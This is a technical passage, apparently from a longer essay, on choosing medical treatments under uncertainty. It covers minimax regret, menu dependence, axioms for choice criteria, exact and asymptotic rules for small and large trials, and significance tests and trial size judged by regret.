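If only x and y are available, the maximum regret of x is four recoveries (under strain 2) and that of y is six (under strain 1), so the planner chooses x. Suppose z also becomes available and yields eleven recoveries under strain 2. The maximum regret of x rises to eleven and that of y to seven, while that of z is eight. The planner now chooses y, so adding z changes the choice from x to y even though nobody receives z.

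This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the ranking of two options does not depend on what else is on the menu. Chernoff regarded the violation as very serious. Manski objects that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable criterion must satisfy the principle, and cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1993 argument that a criterion should be judged in the context of the decision, not by whether it obeys such axioms. Manski himself asks whether the violation harms anyone. A unique minimax-regret choice is always admissible, and in the example y is a defensible choice whether or not z is available.

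Manski's test does not cover who chooses the options to be compared. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that any option with the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable alternative. An interested party could thus influence the decision by proposing an option that nobody will choose. In an example from *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013), a delivery robot has dropped its cupcakes and must choose whether to carry on, go back, or stop and check the damage. Checking has the smallest maximum regret. If an option with twice the gains and losses of carrying on is added, carrying on then has the smallest maximum regret.

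Only an option that would be the best in some state can have this effect. Any other option, such as a treatment that does worse than x under both strains, leaves the regret of the existing options unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (2015) derives the corresponding property, independence of dominated alternatives, from the axioms for minimax regret.

The objection about menu dependence has little force in a trial of two treatments, because removing one leaves no choice to reverse. The planner compares an enormous number of rules, but each rule's regret is measured against the better treatment in the state, so adding or removing other rules doesn't change it. With three or more treatments the objection becomes relevant, though the data can make it harmless. *A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* shows that in trials with matched assignment, the minimax-regret rule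 for two treatments extends to any number. When the outcome is recovery, the rule is to choose the treatment with the most recoveries, and that treatment still has the most if the planner drops one that did worse. Menu dependence is therefore mainly a problem when planners compare several treatments with little or no data on some of them.

### What each criterion gives up

No criterion avoids all of these problems. Milnor began the work that shows why in *Games Against Nature* (1951), and published the results in 1954. He listed properties that a criterion for choice without probabilities ought to have, and asked which criteria have each of them.

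*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives an updated version of the result. It starts with six requirements. The planner must rank all the options consistently, ignore how the states are labeled, and rank an option higher if it is better in every state. Rankings must not jump when payoffs change slightly, and must not change when the same state is listed twice. If two options rank equally, a random mixture of them must rank at least as high. Maximin is the only criterion that meets all six as well as independence of irrelevant alternatives and a weak form of an axiom called independence. Minimax regret is the only one that meets all six, the full independence axiom, and a weaker version of independence of irrelevant alternatives that applies only when the added options are never uniquely best. Since these are different criteria,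 no criterion can meet all six along with both independence of irrelevant alternatives and full independence.

The independence axiom requires a planner who prefers one treatment to another to keep that preference when chance may replace either with the same fallback. A maximin planner can violate it. Suppose that, among a dozen patients, x cures eight under strain 1 and none under strain 2, while y cures two and four. The maximin planner prefers y, because its worst case is two recoveries and that of x is zero. Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether the planner's choice is carried out or a shortage forces everyone onto a fallback treatment, which cures none under strain 1 and ten under strain 2. Then x yields an average of four recoveries under strain 1 and five under strain 2, while y yields one and seven. The maximin planner now prefers x, although the choice matters only if there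 is no shortage. The coin toss halves the regrets of both treatments, so a planner who minimises maximum regret prefers x in both cases.

A planner who gives each strain a probability of one half prefers x, because it cures four people on average and y cures three. If a laboratory then divides strain 2 into two subtypes that respond identically to both treatments, and the planner gives each of the three strains a probability of one third, x cures 2.7 on average and y cures 3.3. The planner switches to y without having learned anything relevant to treatment. To avoid this, the planner can give the two subtypes a quarter each, but then the three strains no longer have equal weights, and the planner needs a well-founded prior to justify them.

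A planner can also take an intermediate position by considering several possible priors and minimising the largest expected regret across them. Halpern and Leung credit Takashi Hayashi (2008) and Stoye with axioms for this rule. It is Bayesian choice when there is only one prior and minimax regret when every prior is allowed. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), Stoye identifies ambiguity, the lack of a single distribution that the planner trusts, with violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives. On this reading, we should expect menu dependence from a planner who minimises regret without a single prior, and Chernoff's objection is a demand that the planner adopt a single prior.

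Puppe and Schlag add that these results require some overlap between the payoffs possible in different states. If every payoff in one group of states is below every payoff in the others, for example because all firms do badly in a recession, the axioms also allow a planner to ignore one of the groups. So an axiomatic defence of maximin or minimax regret depends on which states and outcomes the planner lists.

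### Which states to admit

Maximum regret avoids a prior, but the planner still has to decide which states are possible, and without data that decision can determine which treatment they choose. Suppose again that a cures 60 per cent of patients and p_b could be anything from 0 to 1. If the planner must give everyone the same treatment, choosing a loses up to 0.4 and choosing b loses up to 0.6, so the planner chooses a. If the planner instead rules out values of p_b below 0.3, choosing b loses at most 0.3 while choosing a still loses up to 0.4, so the planner chooses b. A maximin planner would choose a in both cases.

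After a trial, the same exclusion can make no difference. With ten patients on b, the best rule's regret is largest when p_b is about 0.48 or 0.71. If b cures fewer than 30 per cent, too few of the ten patients recover for the planner to adopt it, except very rarely, and regret is below 0.01. Excluding these states therefore changes neither the rule nor its maximum regret. Excluding states in which the treatments differ by roughly one standard error can change the rule, because those are the states that matter on the regret curve. In the extreme case, a planner who is certain that b cures at least 60 per cent adopts it whatever happens in the trial.

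Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, insists that a state space, though subjective, must be credible, and recommends building it from plausible theory and the available data. The planner still has to decide where its boundary lies. Halpern and Leung object that a set of possibilities divides everything sharply into possible and impossible. It is hard to see why a planner should be sure that p_b could be 0.30 but not 0.29. A Bayesian can add that the planner is using something like a prior, one that gives full weight to every state inside the boundary and none to those outside. The planner has fewer judgements to make than a Bayesian, but still has to make some.

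If the planner admits every state to be safe, the state space can become so large that the data are useless, even to a planner who minimises maximum regret. This happened in the earlier case of outcomes with unlimited variance, where no trial improved on a coin toss. Manski reports another case, which Stoye found in 2009. Suppose the planner records something that varies continuously, such as exact blood pressure, and allows the effect of treatment to differ in any way from one value to another. No future patient will have exactly the same blood pressure as anyone in the trial, so the trial gives no information about that patient, and the minimax-regret rule ignores the data. To learn from the trial, the planner has to assume that people with similar blood pressure respond similarly, and decide how similarly.

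## Choosing the treatment with the better sample average

In one common situation, patients either recover or don't, the trial gives each treatment to the same number of them, and the planner knows nothing beforehand that favours either treatment. No rule then has a smaller maximum regret than the empirical success rule with a fair coin for ties, so a planner who simply acts on the averages in the trial report does as well as Savage's criterion allows. With other kinds of outcome, the rule can fall well short of the best rule in a small trial, but it comes close in a large one.

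The planner wants the highest mean outcome and judges a rule by its regret averaged over samples. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, find that a planner who averages the square of regret instead should often split the population between the treatments. The trial must also estimate both means without bias, so that over repeated samples the average outcome in each arm (the group of people on one treatment) equals the mean that the whole population would have on that treatment. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, proves that for every sample size, choosing the treatment with the better sample average is still optimal if the share of people whom the trial cannot reach is small enough.

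The third premise is that the design is symmetric between the arms, and the fourth is that the state space is too. If the planner thinks that cure rates of 0.3 for a and 0.5 for b are possible, then 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b must also be possible. The fourth premise fails if, for example, b is an improved version of a, and the planner is sure that b is at worst two percentage points less effective but might be far better. Giving everyone b without any trial then has a maximum regret of 0.02, while choosing the treatment with the better sample average after a trial with one patient per treatment has a maximum regret of 0.125.

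### A proof with two patients

The trial with one patient per treatment is small enough that the result can be proved by hand. The empirical success rule has a maximum regret of 1/8 in this trial, so the remaining step is to show that no other rule based on the two outcomes has a lower one. The proof uses the game between the planner and nature.

Suppose a fair coin toss determines the cure rates. On heads, the rates are 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b, and on tails they are swapped. The planner knows this but doesn't see how the coin lands.

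| Trial result | Chance on heads (b better) | Chance on tails (a better) | Planner's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the patient on b recovers | 9/16 | 1/16 | b |
| Only the patient on a recovers | 1/16 | 9/16 | a |
| Both recover | 3/16 | 3/16 | either |
| Neither recovers | 3/16 | 3/16 | either |

When only one patient recovers, the odds are nine to one that this patient's treatment is the better one. When the patients tie, the odds are even and all choices are equally good. The empirical success rule is therefore a best reply to every result. A planner who uses it makes a mistake if the only recovery is on the worse treatment (probability 1/16), or if the patients tie and the planner's coin toss picks the worse treatment (probability 3/16). The total probability of a mistake is 1/4, and each mistake loses half a recovery per person, so the average loss is 1/8.

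Since this is the best reply, every rule has an average regret of at least 1/8 against this opponent, and therefore a regret of at least 1/8 in at least one of the two states. The empirical success rule's regret never exceeds 1/8, so it minimises maximum regret.

The planner still needs to break ties with a fair coin. Always choosing a in a tie would also give an average regret of 1/8 when each treatment is equally likely to be the better one, but the regret would be higher if b were always better.

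The same proof works for larger trials. Let n patients receive each treatment, let k_a and k_b be the numbers who recover, and let nature choose with equal chance between the cure rates (p, q) and the swapped rates (q, p), where q is larger than p. The probability of the observed result when b is better, divided by its probability when a is better, is

[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]^(k_b − k_a).

The expression in brackets is greater than 1, so the whole ratio is greater than 1 exactly when more patients recover on b. The planner's best reply is therefore the treatment with more recoveries, whatever p and q are. Let p and q be the rates at which the empirical success rule has its largest regret. The rule treats a and b symmetrically, so its regret is the same after the swap, and its average loss against nature equals its maximum regret. Any other rule has at least this average loss, and so at least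 this regret in one of the two states.

This proof uses both kinds of symmetry. The planner's state space must contain the swapped rates so that nature can choose them. The ratio depends only on the difference in recoveries because both arms have n patients. If the arms differ in size, the ratio has another factor, and the treatment with the higher recovery rate may no longer be the best reply.

### Exact rules for small trials

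The economists Karl Schlag and Jörg Stoye worked out exact rules of this kind in the 2000s. According to Guggenberger and colleagues, Stoye found them for matched pairs, random sampling, and tests of an innovation against a treatment whose results the planner already knows. For matched pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, the exact rule is the empirical success rule.

The smallest attainable maximum regret occurs in states where the two cure rates add up to one, say α for the better treatment and 1 − α for the worse. Each patient's outcome can then be counted as a vote, for the treatment they received if they recover and for the other one if not, and each vote is right with probability α. The planner chooses the treatment with more votes, so regret is the difference in cure rates, 2α − 1, multiplied by the chance that the majority is wrong.

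Adding a patient to a trial with an odd number of patients does not reduce minimal maximum regret. Suppose each patient counts as a vote for the treatment they received if they recover and for the other treatment if they don't, and a twentieth patient is added to a trial of nineteen. The new vote can matter only if it turns a one-vote lead into a tie, which the planner settles with a coin toss. This is as likely to happen when the wrong treatment leads as when the right one does, so the planner's chance of error stays the same. Stoye shows that a trial with an even number of patients therefore has the same minimal maximum regret as a trial with one patient fewer. For example, one patient is as good as two. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide which treatment the patient receives, and the planner gives everyone that treatment if the patient recovers and the other one if not. The planner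 is wrong with probability (1 − δ)/2, where δ is the difference in cure rates, just as with one patient on each treatment.

In the single-patient trial, one arm is empty and has no average to compare, so the exact rule can't always be the empirical success rule. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, concludes that the empirical success rule approximates the exact one well in many cases, but that the two differ significantly in form and in maximum regret for small samples and certain designs.

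A small trial with outcomes other than recovery or failure is one such case. Suppose the outcome is the share of a patient's symptoms that disappear. Treatment a removes 1 per cent of everyone's symptoms, while b removes all the symptoms of half the patients and none of the others'. In a trial with one patient on each, the patient on b gets no relief half the time. The sample average is then 0.01 for a and 0 for b, so the planner gives everyone a. This choice lowers average symptom relief by 0.49, so regret is about 0.245, almost twice the attainable 1/8.

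Schlag converts each outcome into a success or a failure by flipping a coin whose chance of success equals the outcome. The patient on a, who scored 0.01, counts as a success one time in a hundred. The planner then applies the rule for recoveries. Since the coin leaves both means unchanged, maximum regret is again 1/8. Few planners would want to add noise to their data, and they seldom need to, because the problem shrinks quickly as trials grow. With five patients per treatment, a planner makes this particular mistake only if all five patients on b get no relief, which happens one time in 32.

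Adding patients to only one arm can raise the maximum regret of the empirical success rule. Suppose one patient receives a and a thousand receive b. The planner knows p_b, the cure rate of b, almost exactly, but the average on a can only be 0 or 1, so the outcome of the one patient on a nearly always determines the choice. If b cures one patient in two hundred and a cures half, then half the time the patient on a is not cured and the planner gives everyone b. Regret is about 0.247. The maximum is about 0.167 with ten patients on b and 0.125 with one.

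A planner could return to a maximum regret of 0.125 by ignoring all but one of the patients on b, but a better rule exists. If the planner knows p_b exactly and has one patient on a, the smallest attainable maximum regret is about 0.09. The planner attains it by not relying completely on that patient's outcome. For example, if b cures 24 per cent and the patient on a does not recover, the rule still gives a to about 38 per cent of the population. Planners can compute such rules for larger unequal trials by fictitious play.

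When the standard treatment's cure rate is known, the gap in maximum regret between the empirical success rule and the best rule depends on how close that rate is to 0 or 1. With ten patients on the innovation, the empirical success rule is nearly optimal if the standard treatment cures 60 per cent. If the standard treatment cures 95 per cent, a planner who follows the sample average adopts the innovation only if all ten patients recover. The maximum regret is then 0.020, which occurs when the innovation's cure rate is about 86 per cent. The best rule also uses the innovation only if all ten recover, but gives it to about 72 per cent of people and keeps the others on the standard treatment, which lowers maximum regret to 0.014. A sample of ten is too small to distinguish a cure rate of 86 per cent from one of 100 per cent reliably enough to justify switching everyone.

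### A guarantee for any bounded outcome

Exact results need a particular trial design and a lot of algebra. A cruder argument covers every trial in which outcomes lie between known limits. It uses Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality, which limits the probability that an average of bounded outcomes is far from its mean.

Let V be the distance between the highest and lowest possible outcome, and let n people receive each of two treatments whose means differ by δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the worse treatment has an average at least as high as the better one with probability at most exp(−nδ²/V²). Multiplying by the loss, δ, gives

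regret ≤ δ · exp(−nδ²/V²).

The right-hand side is small when δ is small and when δ is large. Setting its derivative to zero gives δ = V/√(2n), and putting this value back in gives

maximum regret ≤ V · (2en)^(−1/2) ≈ 0.43 · V/√n.

Manski derived this bound in 2004. It holds at every sample size, including two patients, and requires no normal approximation or knowledge of the distribution of outcomes.

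The bound is loose. With 145 patients per treatment and recovery as the outcome, it is 0.036, while the near-exact maximum regret is 0.010. The inequality has to hold for outcome distributions of every shape and for deviations of every size, so it overstates the chance of a mistake at the effect sizes that matter. At an effect of about 0.059, where the bound peaks, the inequality limits the chance of choosing the worse treatment only to 61 per cent, while the true chance is about 16 per cent. Because maximum regret falls only with the square root of n, a planner who relied on the bound to reach a given maximum regret would enrol about thirteen times as many patients as necessary.

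Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, extend the argument to any number of treatments, K, and give two bounds. One adds up the possible mistakes. The planner can choose a given inferior treatment only if its average is at least as high as that of the best one, so each inferior treatment contributes at most V(2en)^(−1/2) to regret. There are K − 1 of them, which gives

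maximum regret ≤ (K − 1) · (2e)^(−1/2) · V · n^(−1/2).

With many treatments this sum is too pessimistic, since the planner can make only one of the mistakes at a time. The other bound starts from the sample. Whatever the planner chooses, the loss is no larger than the biggest overestimate of any treatment's advantage over the best one. Hoeffding's work also limits the average of the exponential of such an overestimate, and from this Manski and Tetenov deduce that, for any positive number c,

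maximum regret ≤ (ln K)/c + cV²/(4n).

The choice of c is free, and c = 2√(n ln K)/V makes the right-hand side smallest. The result is

maximum regret ≤ (ln K)^(1/2) · V · n^(−1/2).

The table gives the multiplier of V/√n under each bound.

| Number of treatments | Adding up the mistakes | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 1.27 |
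| 7 | 2.57 | 1.40 |

Adding up the mistakes gives the tighter bound for two or three treatments, and using the largest overestimate gives the tighter one for four or more. The logarithm makes the second multiplier grow slowly, which helps trials that compare many treatments. Going from two treatments to seven raises it by only two thirds, although the planner has six possible wrong choices instead of one. The total number of patients still rises in proportion to the number of treatments, because n counts the patients on each.

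The bounds also cover unequal arms. For two treatments with n_a and n_b patients, the bound is ½e^(−1/2) · V · √(1/n_a + 1/n_b). With V = 1 and twenty patients, it is 0.136 for a ten–ten split and 0.157 for a fifteen–five split. With several treatments, both bounds are largest in states where the treatment with the fewest patients is the best one. Manski and Tetenov prove that, for a fixed total number of patients, equal arms minimize both bounds. This result is about the bounds rather than maximum regret itself, but it agrees with the small examples, in which lopsided trials did badly.

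*A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* proves that the exact result for recoveries and equal arms extends to more than two treatments, again by symmetry. If the planner knows nothing that distinguishes the treatments, their names are arbitrary, and a rule that depends on the names does worse in some states because of it. Among rules that ignore the names, the one that picks the treatment with the most recoveries does best in every state. The argument fails when the arms differ in size, because size then distinguishes the treatments.

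### Effects that shrink as the trial grows

Consistency, the usual defence of acting on estimates, is also too weak to help a planner choose between rules. Suppose the cure rates are 0.45 and 0.55. A planner who follows the sample averages picks the worse treatment about 8 per cent of the time with 100 patients per treatment, and about four times in a million with 1,000. A second planner, who discards half the patients' results and follows the averages of the rest, is wrong less than once in a thousand trials with 1,000 patients per treatment. Both rules are consistent because their error rates go to zero as the trial grows.

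Hirano and Porter's *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules* (2005; published in *Econometrica* in 2009) keeps the problem hard as the sample grows by letting the effect shrink at the rate 1/√n, so that it equals h/√n for some fixed number h. If h = 0.53, the effect is 0.053 with 100 patients per treatment and 0.017 with 1,000. At any sample size the effect is three-quarters of a standard error, and a planner who follows the averages is wrong 23 per cent of the time. Regret peaks when the effect is about this size relative to the standard error, so these cases determine maximum regret. Regret shrinks like 1/√n, so Hirano and Porter multiply it by √n to get a quantity that converges to a limit, about 0.12 in this example.

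Discarding half the data raises the standard error by a factor of √2, so a planner who does this has about 41 per cent higher maximum regret at every large sample size than one who uses all the data. Comparing medians instead of averages also raises maximum regret when outcomes are normally distributed. The sample median estimates the same centre as the average, but its standard error is about 25 per cent larger, and so is maximum regret.

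Hirano and Porter then show that no other rule can do better in large samples than acting on a good estimate. They use statistician Lucien Le Cam's theory of approximating one statistical problem by another. As n grows, the decision problem approaches a simpler one, in which the planner sees one draw from a multivariate normal distribution with unknown means and known variance and decides whether a certain combination of the means is positive. Any sequence of treatment rules that converges as n grows has a counterpart in the simpler problem, so any limit on what planners can achieve with one normal draw also applies to large samples.

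Suppose the planner has an estimate of the effect θ of b relative to a, with standard error σ. By Karlin and Rubin's theorem, the planner need only consider rules that choose b when the estimate is above some cut-off. With a cut-off of zero, the planner wrongly chooses a with probability Φ(−θ/σ) when θ is positive, and maximum regret is 0.17σ. A positive cut-off t increases that probability to Φ((t − θ)/σ), which increases regret for every positive θ and therefore increases maximum regret. A negative cut-off also increases maximum regret, because it increases regret for every negative θ. The planner should therefore choose b whenever the estimate is positive.

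In smooth statistical models with a fixed number of unknowns, a planner reaches this limit by acting on any efficient estimate, such as the maximum likelihood estimate. An efficient estimate has the smallest possible standard error in large samples. Hirano and Porter extend the result to settings where the researcher assumes almost nothing about the distribution of outcomes. Sample averages are already efficient there, so the empirical success rule minimises maximum regret in the limit. This justifies as-if optimisation much better than consistency does, because it compares the rule with every alternative in the states where mistakes do the most harm.

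The argument about cut-offs also relaxes the premises. It uses only the fact that the estimate of the effect is unbiased and normal, so it doesn't require equal arms or interchangeable treatments. If b costs more than a, the planner can subtract the extra cost from the estimated benefit and choose b when the result is positive. The argument also holds if the planner already knows the cure rate of the standard treatment. The fourth premise weakens to the requirement that effects of about three-quarters of a standard error be possible in both directions.

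Unequal arms still reduce precision. With 20 patients on one treatment and 200 on the other, the normal formula gives a maximum regret of about 0.020, compared with 0.011 with 110 on each. But this loss comes from the design of the trial, and the planner can't recover much of it with a better rule. The trial with one patient on treatment a was different because a single yes-or-no outcome is far from normally distributed.

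With more than two treatments, giving everyone the treatment with the highest estimated welfare is again optimal in large samples, provided that the estimates are equally precise. This holds even if outcomes don't lie between known limits. The proof differs from the one for two treatments because a choice among three or more doesn't reduce to a single cut-off. As with equal arms in small trials, the proof relies on the fact that renaming the treatments doesn't change the problem.

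We can't tell from the limit itself how large a sample must be for the limit to be a good guide. For yes-or-no outcomes and equal arms, the exact figures show that five patients per treatment are enough. That is unlikely to be enough for outcomes such as hospital costs, where a few patients account for much of the total and the averages of small groups are far from normally distributed.

### Why a worse estimate can give a better choice

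It would be natural to assume that the sample average works so well in treatment choice because it is the best estimate of the mean. By the same minimax standard, it isn't. Manski recounts a result that the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proved in 1950. They wanted to estimate the mean of an outcome between 0 and 1 from N observations, and measured an estimate's performance by its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. Predicting a person's outcome under squared loss leads to the same problem, because the regret of a prediction is then its mean squared error as an estimate of the mean. If m is the sample average, the estimate with the smallest maximum error is

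(m√N + ½) / (√N + 1).

This formula pulls the average towards ½. If seven patients out of ten recover, the sample average is 0.70 and Hodges and Lehmann's estimate is 0.65. Their estimate is biased unless the true mean is ½, but it varies less from sample to sample. For yes-or-no outcomes, its squared bias and variance always add up to the same mean squared error, 1/[4(√N + 1)²], whatever the true mean is. The mean squared error of the sample average is largest when the true mean is ½, where it equals 1/(4N). With ten observations, the maximum is 0.0144 for Hodges and Lehmann's estimate and 0.025 for the sample average, which is 73 per cent higher. With a hundred observations, the sample average's maximum is 21 per cent higher. A researcher who wanted an estimate for its own sake and minimised maximum regret would therefore not report the sample average.

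A planner who compares two treatments in a balanced trial can ignore all this. Subtracting one adjusted estimate from the other gives

(m_b − m_a) · √n / (√n + 1),

which is the raw difference multiplied by a positive number less than one. In the trial where five of ten patients recovered on a and seven of ten on b, the difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15 but stays positive, so the planner chooses b either way. This is true for every possible result. Plugging in the sample averages and plugging in the better estimates are the same treatment rule, with the same regret in every state. The same holds for a single treatment compared with a known cure rate of ½, because the formula moves the average towards ½ but never across it.

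Squared error depends on how far an estimate is from the truth, so a biased estimate with less random variation can be better than an unbiased one. Regret depends on the estimates only through the choice they lead to, and with two treatments that choice depends only on which estimate is higher. Shrinking both estimates towards the same point by the same proportion cannot change their order, so it cannot change the choice. As-if optimisation can therefore produce an optimal choice from estimates that are not optimal under squared error.

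When the arms differ in size, better estimates can lead to a different choice. Suppose three of four patients recover on a and seventy of a hundred on b. The raw averages, 0.75 and 0.70, favour a. Hodges and Lehmann's formula pulls the smaller arm's average harder towards ½ and gives 0.67 for a and 0.68 for b, which favours b. Neither pair of estimates settles which treatment to choose, because the formula minimises maximum squared error rather than maximum regret, and choosing the better sample average minimises maximum regret only when the arms are equal in size or large.

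The estimate with the smaller error does not necessarily lead to the smaller regret. In the earlier example, the standard treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and ten patients receive b in a trial. A planner who uses the sample average adopts b after seven or more recoveries and tosses a coin at six. A planner who uses Hodges and Lehmann's estimate also adopts b after seven or more, when the estimate is at least 0.65, but keeps the standard treatment for everyone after six, when it is 0.58. Keeping the standard treatment at six instead of tossing a coin raises maximum regret from 0.028 to 0.036.

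## Significance tests and trial size judged by regret

Clinical researchers seldom recommend a new treatment just because it had the better average in a trial. They usually run a significance test of the null hypothesis that the new treatment, b, is no better than the standard treatment, a, and recommend b only if the trial result would be unlikely under that hypothesis. In the usual 5 per cent test, the estimated benefit of b must exceed about 1.645 standard errors. We can compare the maximum regret of this rule with that of choosing whichever treatment had the better average.

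### Every rule for two treatments is a test

A test divides the possible trial results into those that lead the planner to choose a and those that lead to b. Any treatment rule that always gives the whole population a single treatment does the same, so Manski and Tetenov treat such rules and tests as identical. The empirical success rule, which picks the treatment with the better average in the trial, is therefore a test, with a coin toss added for ties. A test's level is the highest chance of adopting b when it is no better than a. If the treatments are equally good, b has the better average half the time, so the empirical success rule is a one-sided test at the 50 per cent level. As Tetenov (2014) recounts in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Herbert Simon argued in 1945 that someone who has to choose now should take the option that the evidence favours, even by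 a small margin.

A planner with two treatments therefore can't avoid testing, and has to decide only how the test should balance two kinds of mistake. A Type I error is adopting b when it is no better than a, and a Type II error is keeping a when b is better. International guidance on drug trials from 1999 gives the conventional limits as 5 per cent for Type I errors and 10 to 20 per cent for Type II errors. No trial can keep the Type II rate that low for every effect, because a 5 per cent test will miss a very small benefit almost 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore pick an effect they consider worth detecting and enrol enough patients to detect it with a probability of 80 or 90 per cent, called the power of the trial.

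Neither error rate depends on how much patients lose from that error. Manski illustrates the problem with an imaginary cancer. Patients live for one year on average with the standard treatment. With the innovation they live for either a third of a year or five years, and nobody knows which. If the innovation is worse, a conventional test leads doctors to adopt it 5 per cent of the time. Patients then lose two thirds of a year, so regret is 1/30 of a year, or about twelve days. If the innovation is better, doctors fail to adopt it 20 per cent of the time. Patients then lose four years, so regret is 4/5 of a year, or nearly ten months, which is the test's maximum regret.

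Swapping the two error rates gives a regret of 2/15 of a year if the innovation is worse and 1/5 if it is better, so maximum regret falls from 4/5 of a year to 1/5. If the estimates are normally distributed with the same spread in both states, the planner can make this swap without adding patients, by lowering the cut-off. Lowering it slightly further, to give error rates of about 23 and 4 per cent, reduces maximum regret to 0.16 of a year, the lowest any cut-off can achieve with this trial.

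### The comparison with 145 patients per treatment

In the calculation by Manski and Tetenov for trials of this size, the empirical success rule had a maximum regret of 0.01 and a one-sided 5 per cent test had one of 0.05. The normal approximation reproduces both figures. The standard error σ is at most 1/√290, or 0.059, so the maximum of 0.17σ for the empirical success rule is 0.010. Under the test, if b is better by θ, the planner wrongly keeps a whenever the estimate is below 1.645σ, so

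regret = θ · Φ(1.645 − θ/σ).

This is largest when θ is about 1.46 standard errors, where it equals 0.84σ, or 0.049.

The test has its largest regret at an effect of about 0.086, when b cures 8.6 more patients per hundred than a. A planner using the test then keeps the worse treatment 57 per cent of the time. Manski gives similar figures, an effect of 0.08 and an error rate of 60 per cent. For the empirical success rule, the formula gives the largest regret at an effect of 0.044, with an error rate of 23 per cent, whereas Manski gives 0.03 and 35 per cent. At an effect of 0.03, the formula gives an error rate of 30 per cent and a regret of 0.009. Regret is nearly the same at both effects, so the disagreement makes little difference to maximum regret.

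Maximum regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so a planner who uses the test needs (0.84/0.17)², or about 24, times as many patients to achieve the same maximum regret as one who follows the averages. Manski and Tetenov's exact calculations give similar ratios for the 5 per cent test. For a maximum regret of 0.01, the empirical success rule needs 145 patients per treatment, the 5 per cent test 3,488 and the 1 per cent test 7,963. For a maximum regret of 0.05, the numbers are 6, 138 and 310.

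### How much deference to the standard treatment a test implies

The best defence of significance tests is that doctors may reasonably think it worse to harm patients with a new treatment than to leave them on an old one that is not quite as good. Regret can include this concern by counting a recovery lost by wrongly adopting b K times as much as one lost by wrongly keeping a. Raising the cut-off for adopting b reduces the loss from wrongly adopting it and increases the loss from wrongly keeping a. The planner minimises the larger of the two weighted maxima by choosing the cut-off at which they are equal. Every test therefore implies a value of K, equal to the unweighted maximum regret when b is better divided by the unweighted maximum regret when b is worse.

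Tetenov reports the weights from an earlier paper (2012). A 5 per cent test implies a K of 102, and a 1 per cent test implies 970. The table shows the losses behind these weights for 145 patients per treatment, using the normal approximation.

| Level of the test | Largest regret if b is better (recoveries per 1,000 people) | Largest regret if b is worse (recoveries per 1,000 people) | Implied weight K |
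|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (empirical success) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 34% | 17 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 5% | 49 | 0.5 | 102 |
| 1% | 74 | 0.08 | 970 |

A planner who thinks that harm from a new treatment is three times as bad as an equal loss from keeping the old one should therefore use a 34 per cent test. To justify a 5 per cent test, the planner would have to accept about a hundred deaths for want of the new treatment to avoid one death caused by it. The weight K needed to justify a 5 per cent test is smaller if the planner counts mistakes without regard to their size. With a tiny effect, the chance of wrongly adopting b is close to the level α and the chance of wrongly keeping a is close to 1 − α, so setting Kα equal to 1 − α gives α = 1/(K + 1). A 5 per cent test then implies a K of 19, but this calculation treats a negligible mistake and a fatal one as equally bad.

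Higher costs or unrecorded side effects don't justify a significance test. A planner can allow for them by subtracting an amount from the estimated benefit that doesn't depend on the size of the trial, but the margin a test requires shrinks as the trial grows. With 145 patients per treatment, b must produce almost ten more recoveries per hundred people to pass the test, and with 14,500 it needs only one more.

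Scepticism about new treatments is a better reason, but it requires a prior. A planner whose prior for the effect is normal and centred on zero will shrink the estimate without changing its sign, and so will still choose the treatment with the better average outcome in the trial. To act like a 5 per cent test in the trial with 145 patients per treatment, a planner whose prior has a standard deviation of five percentage points would have to expect b to be seven points worse than a. Such a planner gives b only an 8 per cent chance of being better. This may be a fair view of an untested compound, but it is an odd one for doctors who agree to randomise patients because they don't know which treatment is better.

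### Why a regulator might still want a test

Regulators have another reason for strict tests, because companies decide which drugs to submit. Tetenov models approval as a game between a regulator and the sponsor of an innovation. The sponsor knows whether the innovation works, and the regulator does not. The regulator announces an approval rule, and the sponsor then decides whether to pay for a trial at cost c in the hope of earning b from approval (in this paragraph and the next, b is an amount of money). If the innovation is useless, the sponsor gets approval with probability α, the level of the test, and expects to earn α · b. The sponsor will not bother with a trial if this is less than c, so the regulator can deter useless innovations by setting

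α < c/b.

Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion to the company. A significance test at just under 5 per cent makes it unprofitable for the company to run a trial of a drug it knows is useless. If the regulator instead approved every drug that did better than the standard treatment in its trial, any company that would earn more than twice the cost of the trial from approval would gain by submitting useless drugs. Approving one such drug might do little harm, but companies could propose an almost unlimited number of them. Tetenov shows that as a Bayesian regulator becomes more convinced that most potential proposals are bad, the best approval rule approaches a significance test.

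This argument supports significance tests, but not a universal level of 5 per cent. If approval of the same drug were worth $5 billion, the level would have to be below 1 per cent, and for a rare disease with a small market it could be well above 5 per cent. It also depends on sponsors who profit from approval, so it doesn't apply to a hospital that compares two treatments its doctors already use.

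### How many patients a near-optimal choice needs

Researchers choose the size of a trial by its statistical power, and critics call trials that fall short of the conventional level "underpowered". Manski and Tetenov quote a 2002 article in which the physician Scott Halpern and two colleagues report that such studies have been considered "scientifically useless" and therefore unethical. If the aim is to choose a treatment, trials don't divide sharply into useful and useless, since even a trial with two patients reduces maximum regret to 1/8, from 1/2 for a coin toss.

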